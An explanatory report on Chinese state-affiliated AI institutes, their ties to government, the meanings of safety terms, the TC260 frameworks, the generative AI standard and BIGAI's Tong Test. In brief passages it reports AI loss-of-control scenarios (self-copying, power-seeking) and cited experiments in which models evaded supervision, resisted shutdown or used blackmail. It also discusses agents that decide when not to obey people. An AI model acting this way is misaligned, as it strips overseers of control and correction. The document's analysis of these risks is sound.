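# How Chinese state-affiliated AI institutes describe autonomy, trust and safety

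## Which institutes are these, and how are they tied to the state?

China's central and local governments have founded or funded several research institutes that work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and on how people and such machines could work together. The main ones are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018; the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020; Shanghai AI Laboratory; and two Beijing bodies led by the researcher Zeng Yi that specialise in AI safety. Together they train models, build robots, publish papers and advise officials, and their directors often give speeches. Autonomy, trust and safety recur throughout this material, but the Chinese terms for them do not correspond exactly to the English ones.

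An institute is "state-affiliated" here if a central or local government founded, funds or supervises it, even if it is legally a non-profit. Each institute has somewhat different backers.

### The institutes and their patrons

BIGAI's ties to the state are the easiest to identify because it advertises them. Its 2026 recruiting brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general artificial intelligence"), describes the institute as a non-profit under the guidance of Beijing's Communist Party committee and city government. The brochure names the city's science commission and the national ministries of science and education as supporters. BIGAI's founder and director is Zhu Songchun (also written Song-Chun Zhu), a computer-vision researcher who spent 28 years in the United States and returned to China in September 2020 to set up the institute.

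BIGAI says on its English website that its mission is a unified theory of AI that will create "general intelligent agents for lifting humanity". These agents would generate their own tasks from built-in values. Peking University's profile for job-seekers, *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the same mission and adds the motto "serving national strategies and leading world innovation", which the English slogan leaves out. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, regards BIGAI as the only Chinese lab that openly takes AGI as its sole mission. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, BIGAI has room for 1,000 staff and has recruited some 30 leading scientists educated at top American and British universities.

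The ties to the state go beyond the founding money. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up a state key laboratory for general AI with the science ministry's approval. In its brochure, BIGAI also lists a Beijing municipal laboratory for "AI safety and standards" among its platforms and credits it with expert proposals for AI legislation. But BIGAI has commercial ties as well. The brochure advertises a family of companies, one of which has raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors.

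Zhu heads Peking University's AI institute and its school of intelligence science, and he sits on the 14th National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that meets alongside the legislature. Its members can submit proposals but cannot pass laws. The seat does let Zhu put his views to officials. For example, he spoke at an education ministry meeting with legislators and CPPCC members in January 2026, according to the university. In 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) named him a national model worker.

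The public evidence on BAAI's ties to the state concerns political sponsorship more than budgets. In a late 2019 speech carried by the news site 环球网, Yin Yong, then a vice-mayor of Beijing, called BAAI a new-type research institution that the city strongly supported, and said he hoped it would become a "major strategic platform" gathering top scientists from around the world. Yin and a vice-minister of science, Li Meng, both addressed BAAI's annual conference the following June, according to the Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government's *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (2020). BAAI's publicity abroad has a different emphasis. Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026), a promotional text for this year's conference, calls BAAI a "world-leading non-profit AI research institute" and dwells on its Turing Award speakers. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Wang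 Zhongyuan headed BAAI in June 2026, when it released four AI agents, including one for diagnosing heart disease from scans, according to the China Securities Journal's *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (郑, 2026).

The Berlin think tank MERICS classifies Shanghai AI Laboratory as another state-backed institute of the new type. According to MERICS's *Profile*, such labs are at the front of advanced AI development in China, as large technology companies are in the United States. The director, Zhou Bowen, worked at IBM for 14 years and then ran AI research at the retailer JD.com. MERICS dates his appointment to July 2024, but his Tsinghua University faculty page, *Bowen Zhou*, lists him as director from April 2024.

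Zhou was still director and chief scientist in September 2026, when *周伯文：科学研究是下一个编程* (江, 2026) reported his plans for AI that can carry out scientific research from start to finish. In July, *WAIC大咖说* (黄, 2026) had introduced him as chief scientist of Pujiang Laboratory and attributed much the same research agenda to that body. The two names seem to refer to one organization, or to two that overlap heavily. Also in July, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (范 and 江, 2026), an interview for the Shanghai news site The Paper, called the Shanghai laboratory a "national-level strategic science and technology force". This is an official category, and it puts the laboratory closer to central priorities than the word "Shanghai" suggests.

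Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national academy. He leads two safety bodies with different parents:

- **The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI).** Several city bureaus set it up in September 2024, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Its supervisor is the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, which is an industry regulator and not a science funder. Beijing Normal University, whose researchers work with it, describes its mission as a systematic framework for AI safety and governance that connects research, self-regulation by industry and government oversight.
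- **The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment.** The Institute of Automation leads it, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. Superalignment means keeping systems that are more capable than people aligned with them. Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile* counts more than 50 researchers and sets out the goal of a "Beijing Approach" to safe and controllable superintelligence.

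Zeng also sits on the board of China's national committee for the governance of new-generation AI and on the UN's advisory body on AI (SCAI, *Yi ZENG*, 2025). He was still dean of Beijing-AISI in November 2025, when he lectured at Peking University's Yenching Academy (Yenching Academy, *Zeng Yi*, 2025). The English names of these bodies vary. The laboratory also appears as "Safe AI and Superalignment", and a November 2025 conference report by Beijing Normal University (2025) calls Beijing-AISI the "Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance".

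These groups overlap. In March 2025 Beijing announced a "collaborative innovation matrix" for AI safety of seven municipal laboratories, including Zeng's superalignment laboratory and the "safety and standards" laboratory that BIGAI advertises.

### A legal form between ministry and company

BIGAI, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-AISI are all labelled "new-type research and development institutions" (新型研发机构). These are independent legal entities that can take money from several kinds of funder and have more freedom over hiring and pay than traditional state institutes. They can register as non-profits, public institutions or companies, so an institute can be both non-profit and state-backed.

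Local governments keep control of new-type institutions through registration, evaluation and funding. Shanghai has issued rules for registering them and reviewing their performance, and had 36 on its register by the time of a recent annual report from the city's science commission, STCSM. In an earlier edition, STCSM promised long-term funding as an incentive for institutions to take on strategic tasks. The Beijing municipal government's draft AI plan for 2023–2025, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, groups new-type institutions with universities and leading companies as "strategic science and technology forces" that the city should deploy in a coordinated way.

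BIGAI describes a division of labour in which university professors explore freely with their students, off-campus institutes such as BIGAI assemble the results into working systems, and joint laboratories with large companies turn those systems into products that meet national needs. It calls this arrangement a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), the official term for concentrating the country's resources on priority technologies.

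### Who can speak for the state

Despite these ties, a director's speech is not government policy. The clearest evidence comes from the period when foreign governments could not find a Chinese counterpart to their own AI safety institutes. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* described Beijing and Shanghai bodies competing for promotion to national status. Beijing-AISI had chosen an abbreviation that matched the foreign institutes' and had hosted the British institute for a meeting. The competition suggests that none of these bodies yet had a national mandate.

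The China AI Safety and Development Association, a consortium, emerged in early 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, listed eight members, including BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Institute of Automation. Neither BIGAI nor Beijing-AISI was on the list. DigiChina saw no clear sign that the association was a formal government office, though all its members were under state supervision. The association had no staff or budget of its own when AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* examined it, but an official of the state planning commission had publicly confirmed that the government was behind it.

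Matthew Johnson reads the situation quite differently. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is a top-priority project within an increasingly centralised Party planning apparatus, with BIGAI as a flagship. The founding facts are on his side: a city government and a national ministry did pay for an institute with AGI in its name. They establish that officials wanted the research done, which is a good deal less than showing that the leadership shares Zhu's account of what AGI is or what it's for. On questions of policy, then, it matters a lot who issued a text. From most to least authoritative:

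1. **Laws and binding regulations**, which create duties that officials can enforce.
2. **Party and government documents**, such as plans and guidelines, which steer officials and money. A draft counts for less than a final text, and the Beijing plan quoted above is a consultation draft.
3. **Institute statements**, such as mission statements and brochures. These commit the institute and nobody above it, and they are often written to attract recruits or funders.
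4. **Leaders' speeches and interviews**, which commit the speaker. Many reach English readers only after a journalist has summarised them and a translator has worked on the summary.
5. **Research papers**, which commit their authors.

The order applies only to authority. A paper that reports an experiment is better evidence of what a system can do than any plan or speech. The institutes can also influence the officials above them, because they help draft the proposals that officials later adopt.

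### Five Chinese terms and their translations

| Term | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| 安全 (*anquan*) | Safety, as in no accidental harm; also security, as in protection from threats, including threats to the state |
| 可控 (*kekong*) | Controllable: people can direct and stop the system; in industrial policy, also free of dependence on foreign suppliers |
| 可信 (*kexin*) | Trustworthy: reliable enough to be relied on |
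| 自主 (*zizhu*) | Autonomous, of a machine; independent or self-reliant, of a country |
| 通用人工智能 | Artificial general intelligence; or general-purpose AI, a weaker idea |

*Anquan* is the most difficult term because it can mean either safety or security. According to DigiChina, it clearly means safety at the international AI safety summits but carries both meanings within China, where balancing *anquan* with development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. The new association's name puts development first in Chinese but safety first in English. The promise of "solid security assurance" for AI innovation in one English profile of Beijing-AISI becomes "solid safety guarantees" in another version of the same profile, also from Beijing Normal University. The work itself can be ambiguous too. Among the achievements of the "safety and standards" laboratory, BIGAI lists a 2024 cyber-defence exercise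 run by the Ministry of Public Security, in which a platform for attacking large models was used to test their *anquan*. An English speaker would probably call that security, though a safety researcher would recognise the method.

*Kexin* describes a system, and Chinese has a separate word, 信任 (*xinren*), for the trust a person feels. In his September 2026 speech, Zhou said he wanted scientific AI to be trustworthy (可信赖, a term closely related to *kexin*) and observed that scientists were gradually coming to trust and depend on it. Scientists could come to trust AI that isn't trustworthy. *Kexin* is also used for things that have little to do with how an AI behaves, such as the "trusted data space" that one of BIGAI's affiliated companies sells for handling data ownership and privacy.

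Context normally shows which sense of *zizhu* is meant, but a headline has very little context. In July 2026, 新京报's *直击WAIC｜朱松纯：中国要走出一条自主AGI发展之路* (2026) reported Zhu's view that China must take a *zizhu* road to AGI. Here *zizhu* describes China's road. A hasty translation as "autonomous AGI" would turn this into a claim about machines that act by themselves, which Zhu also wants. BIGAI's brochure uses both senses, saying that general AI should have *zizhu* perception and decision-making and that China should build a *zizhu* system of thought.

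Specialists translate 通用人工智能 differently. CSET's translators used "general purpose AI" throughout a January 2025 interview with Zhu (Yuan 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*), explaining in a note that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI and not one that resembles human cognition. CSET's analysts use "AGI" when writing about Zhu's institute, BIGAI. "AGI" is the better translation for BIGAI, because the institute's brochure gives "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" as the international name of the field and its logo is built from those three letters. In a city plan or a Party communiqué, the term may refer to something much more modest.

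In 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone in Wuhan announced a platform as a basis for 自主可控通用人工智能, which CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* translates as "autonomously controllable AGI". 自主可控 is a stock phrase of Chinese industrial policy for technology that the country owns and can maintain without foreign suppliers. Huawei's involvement makes that the likelier meaning here, although the English sounds like a safety claim, perhaps about a superintelligence that keeps itself in check. If 通用人工智能 also means "general-purpose AI" rather than "AGI", the partners were promising general-purpose AI built on a domestic supply chain and made no claim about whether people could switch it off.

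## What do official documents mean by safe, controllable and trustworthy AI?

Much of the official vocabulary is older than the institutes. In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017, China's State Council listed "hybrid enhanced intelligence" among the fields in which the country should make important progress by 2020. The term covers systems in which a person checks or completes the machine's work. The State Council also called for basic theory on "human-machine blended intelligence", which gave later research on human-machine collaboration a national mandate. But the same list of goals includes "autonomous intelligence systems", and the State Council wanted breakthroughs by 2025 in AI that could learn autonomously. It did not rank either kind of system above the other.

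The State Council promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. Its opening list of dangers was fairly ordinary, covering jobs, privacy, legal theory, and international relations. But from the start, national policy treated AI as a means of maintaining security at least as much as a threat to it. The Council expected AI to help keep order by detecting changes in "group cognition" early enough for officials to react.

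### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). TC260 writes technical standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. It has published a version of the framework every September since 2024.

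The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The newsletter Geopolitechs likened it to a declaration in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework's more extreme scenarios already included self-aware AI beyond human control.

Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, gives more practical guidance than the first version, which sorted risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its application. The second version added "derivative" risks, the effects of mass adoption on society and the environment, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Inherent risks include biased algorithms and poisoned training data, application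 risks include vulnerabilities in AI products and their misuse in critical infrastructure, and derivative risks include job losses and strain on electricity supplies. Version 2.0 also proposes grading risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

Version 2.0 uses "loss of control" (失控) for two different events. In the first, terrorists could extract the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from models, whose broad training datasets may contain them. In the second, the AI itself seeks power. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes a passage in which TC260 does not rule out a sudden leap in intelligence, after which an AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, with "risks of vying with humanity for control". More broadly,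 *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing.

The remedies are modest compared with the second scenario. Sheehan and Singer (2025) list the main ones in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. Developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training. People should hold final decision-making authority at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch works only while the system can't prevent its use, and it would do little about copies running elsewhere.

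Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework gives "trustworthy" a more definite meaning than the word usually has. A new governance principle pairs trustworthy application with preventing loss of control, and an appendix sets out requirements for trustworthy AI, including ultimate human control and value alignment (making a system's goals match those of people).

The document describes a more immediate risk from open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A defect in a popular base model spreads to everything built on it, and criminals can retrain such a model for their own use. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the problem. The document proposes strengthening assessment of how flaws spread, which they find unsatisfying. It's hard to see how better assessment would stop a criminal who already has the model.

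None of this is legally binding. The official announcement, in Geopolitechs' translation, describes version 2.0 as a "technical document" of the committee. China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, with specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgements include Alibaba, Huawei, and leading laboratories and universities. They compare the document's status to that of the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a map of the technical standards needed to implement it.

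People from the institutes also explain the document to the public. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a commentary for the CAC's website that called version 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance. According to Jiang, Wang thought the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang named national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity as the three things to protect.

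### The test that chatbots must pass

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public, is much more concrete. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it jointly with the national standards body, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. An annex lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
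|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, privacy, reputation | 20 |
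| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or infrastructure | 20 |

The core socialist values are the Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. The first item under that heading is incitement to overthrow the socialist system, but several others, such as the promotion of terrorism, would also appear on a similar list from a Western company.

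To assess a model, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. It puts questions to the model and samples the answers, at least 90 per cent of which must contain none of the listed risks. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should not. The second set must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics and has to give acceptable answers.

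Before training, a provider must reject any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with a minimum of 200 for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The keyword library therefore gives more weight to political content than to discrimination, but the question bank has the same minimum for each risk in both categories.

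None of the 31 items explicitly covers helping with weapons, or a model deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. A catch-all for content that other laws prohibit might cover instructions for making a weapon, but it would not cover loss of control, because it applies to what a system writes and loss of control concerns what a system does.

The drafters included the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, which is closely tied to Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi works. The name Wang Yingchun appears among the individual drafters. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security are also listed, but BIGAI and BAAI are not. So at least two of the institutional networks that write about catastrophic risk also helped write the rules on political content.

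This is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing system through which the CAC approves public chatbots for release, so companies that want approval have good reason to comply. In the introduction to its translation, CSET cautions that the stricter data measures may be difficult to enforce while Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

### One word for several dangers

The standard uses *anquan*, which means both safety and security, for a wide range of risks. The drafters' own English title has "security requirements", but CSET's translators chose "safety" because the text deals more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate sabotage. English readers would not expect either word to cover separatism and subversion, which come first in the standard's list of risks. *Anquan* also covers cyber security in the usual sense, as providers must inspect models for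 backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and guard against malicious inputs. It covers serious factual errors by a medical chatbot as well, and in TC260's framework it extends to the survival of humanity.

A draft regulation from the industry ministry (MIIT) and other departments requires ethics committees to confirm that a technology doesn't endanger human lives or undermine the Party-led social order, according to CSET's summary of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The government issued a final trial version in April 2026. National rules on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) followed in May. According to the policy summary *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, they came about two weeks after officials blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus.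 The security concern there was keeping the company under Chinese ownership.

Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", a developer can truthfully report that its model has passed an *anquan* assessment even if nobody checked whether the model would help build a weapon. But an official who calls for stronger *anquan* may mean exactly what a Western safety researcher hopes, and readers can't tell which meaning is intended from the word alone.

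### Xi Jinping's speech and the third framework

Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), opens with four questions for the age, the first of which is "How to get along with thinking machines?" It then makes four recommendations, with innovation first and safety second. Xi says that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that it is "always under human control". Near the end, he calls for constantly refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

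Xi uses the vocabulary of security broadly, even within a single paragraph on safety. He asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", then objects to countries "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a complaint about American restrictions on technology exports. Later in the speech, the official translators render the aim as "safe, secure and controllable", using both English meanings of *anquan*. The speech also describes AI as a "tool", an awkward description of BIGAI's planned agents, since they would generate their own tasks.

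In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS identifies Xi's speech at the conference as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised the danger for future technologies in general. Arcesati notes that "controllable" may refer to political control or cyber security as well as to domestic technology, and she doubts that the speech proves a concern with alignment as the international safety community understands it. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

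Xi's reference in the speech to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) does suggest attention to the models themselves. Arcesati reads "inherent" as possibly referring to flaws in model design. The two terms match two of the three categories in TC260's version 2.0, whose English text uses "derivative" instead of "secondary". Xi's speechwriters seem to have drawn on the committee's classification, which would mean that technical guidance reached the top leader within a year.

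The emphasis on loss of control may be lighter than the full text suggests. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), an account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the line about human control but omits both the "trusted tool" and the call to forestall loss of control. The account is condensed and had to omit something, but loss of control was not among its main points.

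Two months after the speech, on 14 September, TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework refers to Xi's four questions in its preface and adopts the instruction to strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is *anquan* and controllable. The preface describes automated cyberattacks of growing scale and intelligence, and models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. The comparable warning in version 2.0 concerned a future leap that "cannot be excluded", whereas version 3.0 states that AI has already shown signs of accelerating itself.

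The new version keeps the principle on trustworthy application and loss of control, as well as the appendix on trustworthy AI, and adds a separate framework for managing the risks of agents. It also calls innovative development the "first priority" (第一要务), while giving development and *anquan* equal weight. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a CAC data centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the drafting bodies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported that "the Chinese government" had issued the document, which made the framework sound more like a regulation than it is.

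Officials continued to address wider risks in October, when the State Council's general office issued opinions on adapting employment to AI, according to the index of official documents in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*. The government also consulted that month on changes to its catalogue of restricted technology exports.

### Does political security come first?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, argued in 2025 that Western researchers had been too quick to see their own fears in Chinese documents. Colville's main evidence is the generative AI standard. One of the bodies behind the standard helped to produce sample questions that were marketed as a supplement to it. These questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and they class Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity".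 Colville also asked three approved Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The answers from Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work. The answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 included some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Zhipu's model also gave an answer about Taiwan's democratization, which denied that there was any such process.

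A handful of prompts is a small test, and the sample questions are not part of the standard itself. Colville also plays down the overlap with Western practice, since the 31 risks include harm to a person's mental health and the promotion of extremism. The argument about priority is stronger, because a provider must satisfy the CAC on content before it can legally launch a chatbot, while the passages on machines escaping human control set no such condition for launch. Colville adds that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a much-praised safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the standards, which gives some indication of what they meant by "safety".

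Sheehan and Singer, whose earlier work Colville criticises, concede much of this. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and will probably remain so, but that concern about weapons and loss of control over AI has grown alongside it. They also dispute the suspicion that the framework is meant for foreign audiences, noting that TC260 released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly and reached a foreign audience there.

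Official documents described loss of control as an extreme scenario in 2024 and made preventing it a governing principle in 2025. In 2026, Xi himself addressed it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Safety used to come last in leaders' remarks, and officials regarded the dangers of foundation models (the large general models on which most applications are built) as distant while Chinese models lagged. Chinese models are now near the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic.

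Discussion outside government has come closer to the Western one than Arcesati's doubts about the leadership might suggest. In a Fudan University report for the July conference, Yao and colleagues describe models that appear to follow human rules while evading supervision. They cite experiments in which American models resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail, and they call for red lines against the systemic loss of control of highly autonomous systems. The danger they describe is recognisably alignment risk, though a university think tank can't commit the state to their position.

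Colville's evidence shows that regulators prioritize political content in enforcement. It doesn't show that this crowds out work on frontier risks, because attention to those risks has grown while the content rules have stayed in force. The two concerns may even support each other, because a Party determined to keep control has its own reasons to fear a machine that nobody controls. But the content rules have far more legal force than the provisions on frontier risks. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article directing the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention, without detailed duties for companies. The legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has published no official draft of a comprehensive law.

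A better test of official concern would be whether a standard sets a pass mark on tests for dangerous capabilities or resistance to human control, and whether the CAC requires models to meet it before release. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. TC260's first framework quickly led to finished standards, but the early ones that Sheehan and Singer mention covered the labelling of AI-generated content rather than dangerous capabilities or human control.

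## Why does BIGAI want machines that set their own tasks?

Xi called AI a "trusted tool", meaning something that waits for instructions. Zhu Songchun and his colleagues at BIGAI think such a machine can't be generally intelligent, however many instructions it can follow. People notice that something needs doing because they care how things turn out, and then work out how to do it. BIGAI wants machines to do the same, using built-in values to generate their own tasks, and it treats this ability as part of the definition of AGI.

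The reasons are mostly practical. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, gives the example of a household robot that finds a crying baby. The robot might ignore the baby because nobody trained it to respond. It might also find a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside a spilled cup of coffee and throw the money out with the rubbish. Developers can write more rules and collect more training data, but both are finite, and situations that neither covers keep arising in homes, clinics and earthquake ruins. An agent with its own drives could respond to such a situation and learn from the result.

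In another of BIGAI's examples, a small child asks the robot for sharp scissors, and the robot ought to refuse. So the autonomy BIGAI has in mind includes deciding when not to obey a person. This is sensible with a small child but more troubling when an adult wants to switch the machine off.

### The five features in the Tong Test

The Tong test takes its name from 通, the first character of the Chinese word for "general". Peng and colleagues list five features it should measure: infinite tasks, self-driven task generation, value alignment, causal understanding and embodiment.

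The demand for infinite tasks rests on the argument that if a system that can do 100 tasks isn't general, one more task won't make it so, and the same holds for any number. This is the old puzzle of the heap of sand, in which adding one grain never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet heaps exist. The argument shows that any cut-off would be arbitrary, but not that generality needs infinitely many tasks. In practice, Peng and colleagues would test a finite sample.

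BIGAI's researchers expect values to motivate an agent to set its own tasks. They use "value" in something closer to its everyday sense, to mean a standing preference that doesn't depend on the task, such as preferring tidiness to mess or cooperation to competition. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the value of a situation is the reward the system can expect from then on if it follows a given policy. Developers could write some standing preferences into the agent directly, for instance by giving human safety a high value, and the agent could learn others from people's feedback. Peng and colleagues think people would come to trust such an agent for its values as well as its abilities.

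Causal understanding connects a value to an action. In BIGAI's example, hunger gives a monkey the goal of getting bananas, and because gravity keeps it from jumping two metres, it climbs the tree. Embodiment lets the agent act and see what happens, although the body can be simulated.

### A cup on the edge of a table

Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

Each φ is a set of possible states of the world:

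φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, 2, …, k}

Here *s* is a complete state of the environment, each *f_i* measures one feature of it, and *t_i* is the value that feature must have. They use sets because it is difficult to get a room into exactly the same state twice, and any state with the right features will do. A feature can be physical, such as the distance between two objects, or social, such as where another person probably thinks an object is.

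In one of their test scenes, a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. They give no measurements, so the features and numbers here are illustrative. Let *f*₁ be 1 if the cup is at least 10 centimetres from the edge and 0 if it is closer, and let *f*₂ be 1 if the cup is upright and 0 if it isn't.

| | *f*₁: away from the edge | *f*₂: upright |
|---|---|---|
| Before (φ_initial) | 0 | 1 |
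| After (φ_target) | 1 | 1 |

The colour of the cup and the position of the chairs don't matter, so the same task can arise in thousands of different rooms. In the Tong Test, the tester arranges the first row of the table and gives no instruction, so the agent has to come up with the second row itself. An ordinary benchmark would supply both rows and measure whether the agent could get from one to the other.

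If the agent moves the cup inwards, Peng and colleagues would take that as a sign that it values safety. That is a reasonable first guess, but an agent that merely preferred tidy tables might do the same. If the agent leaves the cup alone, it may be indifferent to safety, or it may have failed to detect the cup or to predict that the cup could fall and break. A tester could narrow down the explanations by ordering the agent to move the cup, which would show whether it can, and then by putting the cup on the edge of a very messy table. An agent that valued safety should go to the cup first, whereas one that preferred tidiness might start anywhere.

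Peng and colleagues separate ability from motive by describing an agent as two systems. The U-system is its understanding of physical and social rules, and the V-system is the set of value functions behind its self-driven behaviour. The test gives each agent six numbers, five for abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and one for values. The agent's level in each category is the level of the hardest task it completes. Clearing a table, for example, might need level 2 in vision, level 3 in movement and reasoning, and level 2 in values. The five value levels, which draw on psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs, rise from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group.

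All of this was a proposal. In the blog post *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), an early reader liked the direction but found that the paper didn't quite lay out an operational test. Peng and colleagues do describe a platform. Oddly, if a model lacks an ability that the test needs, the platform supplies one from a built-in library. A language model with no body could then take the test, but part of its score would reflect the platform's abilities.

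### C-U-V and the virtual child

Zhu later added a third component. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a 2025 talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, he describes an agent by its cognitive architecture (C), its skills (U) and its values (V). Any AGI system is then a point in a space with these three coordinates.

BIGAI's main example is TongTong, a virtual little girl who "lives and learns" in simulated environments with realistic physics and social interactions. Zhu says that TongTong's desires and goals come from her own value system and generate her plans and actions, and that the Tong Test puts her intelligence level with that of a child of three or four. He also calls her "self-conscious". BIGAI built the agent, designed the test and did the grading, and the abstract contains no scores, so these claims reflect what BIGAI believes it has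 built.

Zhu ends by promising to discuss how morality and social norms emerge from the C-U-V framework "as a solution to AGI safety". The framework itself gives a reason to doubt this solution. If C, U and V are separate coordinates in a space of possible agents, then for every capable agent with good values there is a possible agent with the same architecture and skills but bad values. The framework can describe the safety problem quite well, but something else has to keep developers from building agents with bad values and keep agents from learning them.

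### TongSIM and its tests

BIGAI described a large public version of its simulated world in December 2025. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers 115 indoor scenes, including flats, cafés and medieval castles, and a continuous outdoor town with schools, medical facilities and traffic. Agents can interact with thousands of objects in 28 ways. The researchers also built five kinds of test.

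| Test | Best automated result | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| Find and collect paper balls scattered through several rooms | 60% success | 100% success |
| Collect supplies in a team after a flood, avoiding moving hazards | 19.24 points per agent (random movement: −6.51) | Not reported |
| Steer a robot through 30 randomly moving pedestrians | 43.1 out of 100 | 92.7 out of 100 |
| Complete eight kinds of household task, from counting objects to packing luggage | 24.53 out of 100 | Not reported |
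| Learn guests' preferences and arrange their seats | 47.8 average score | Not reported |

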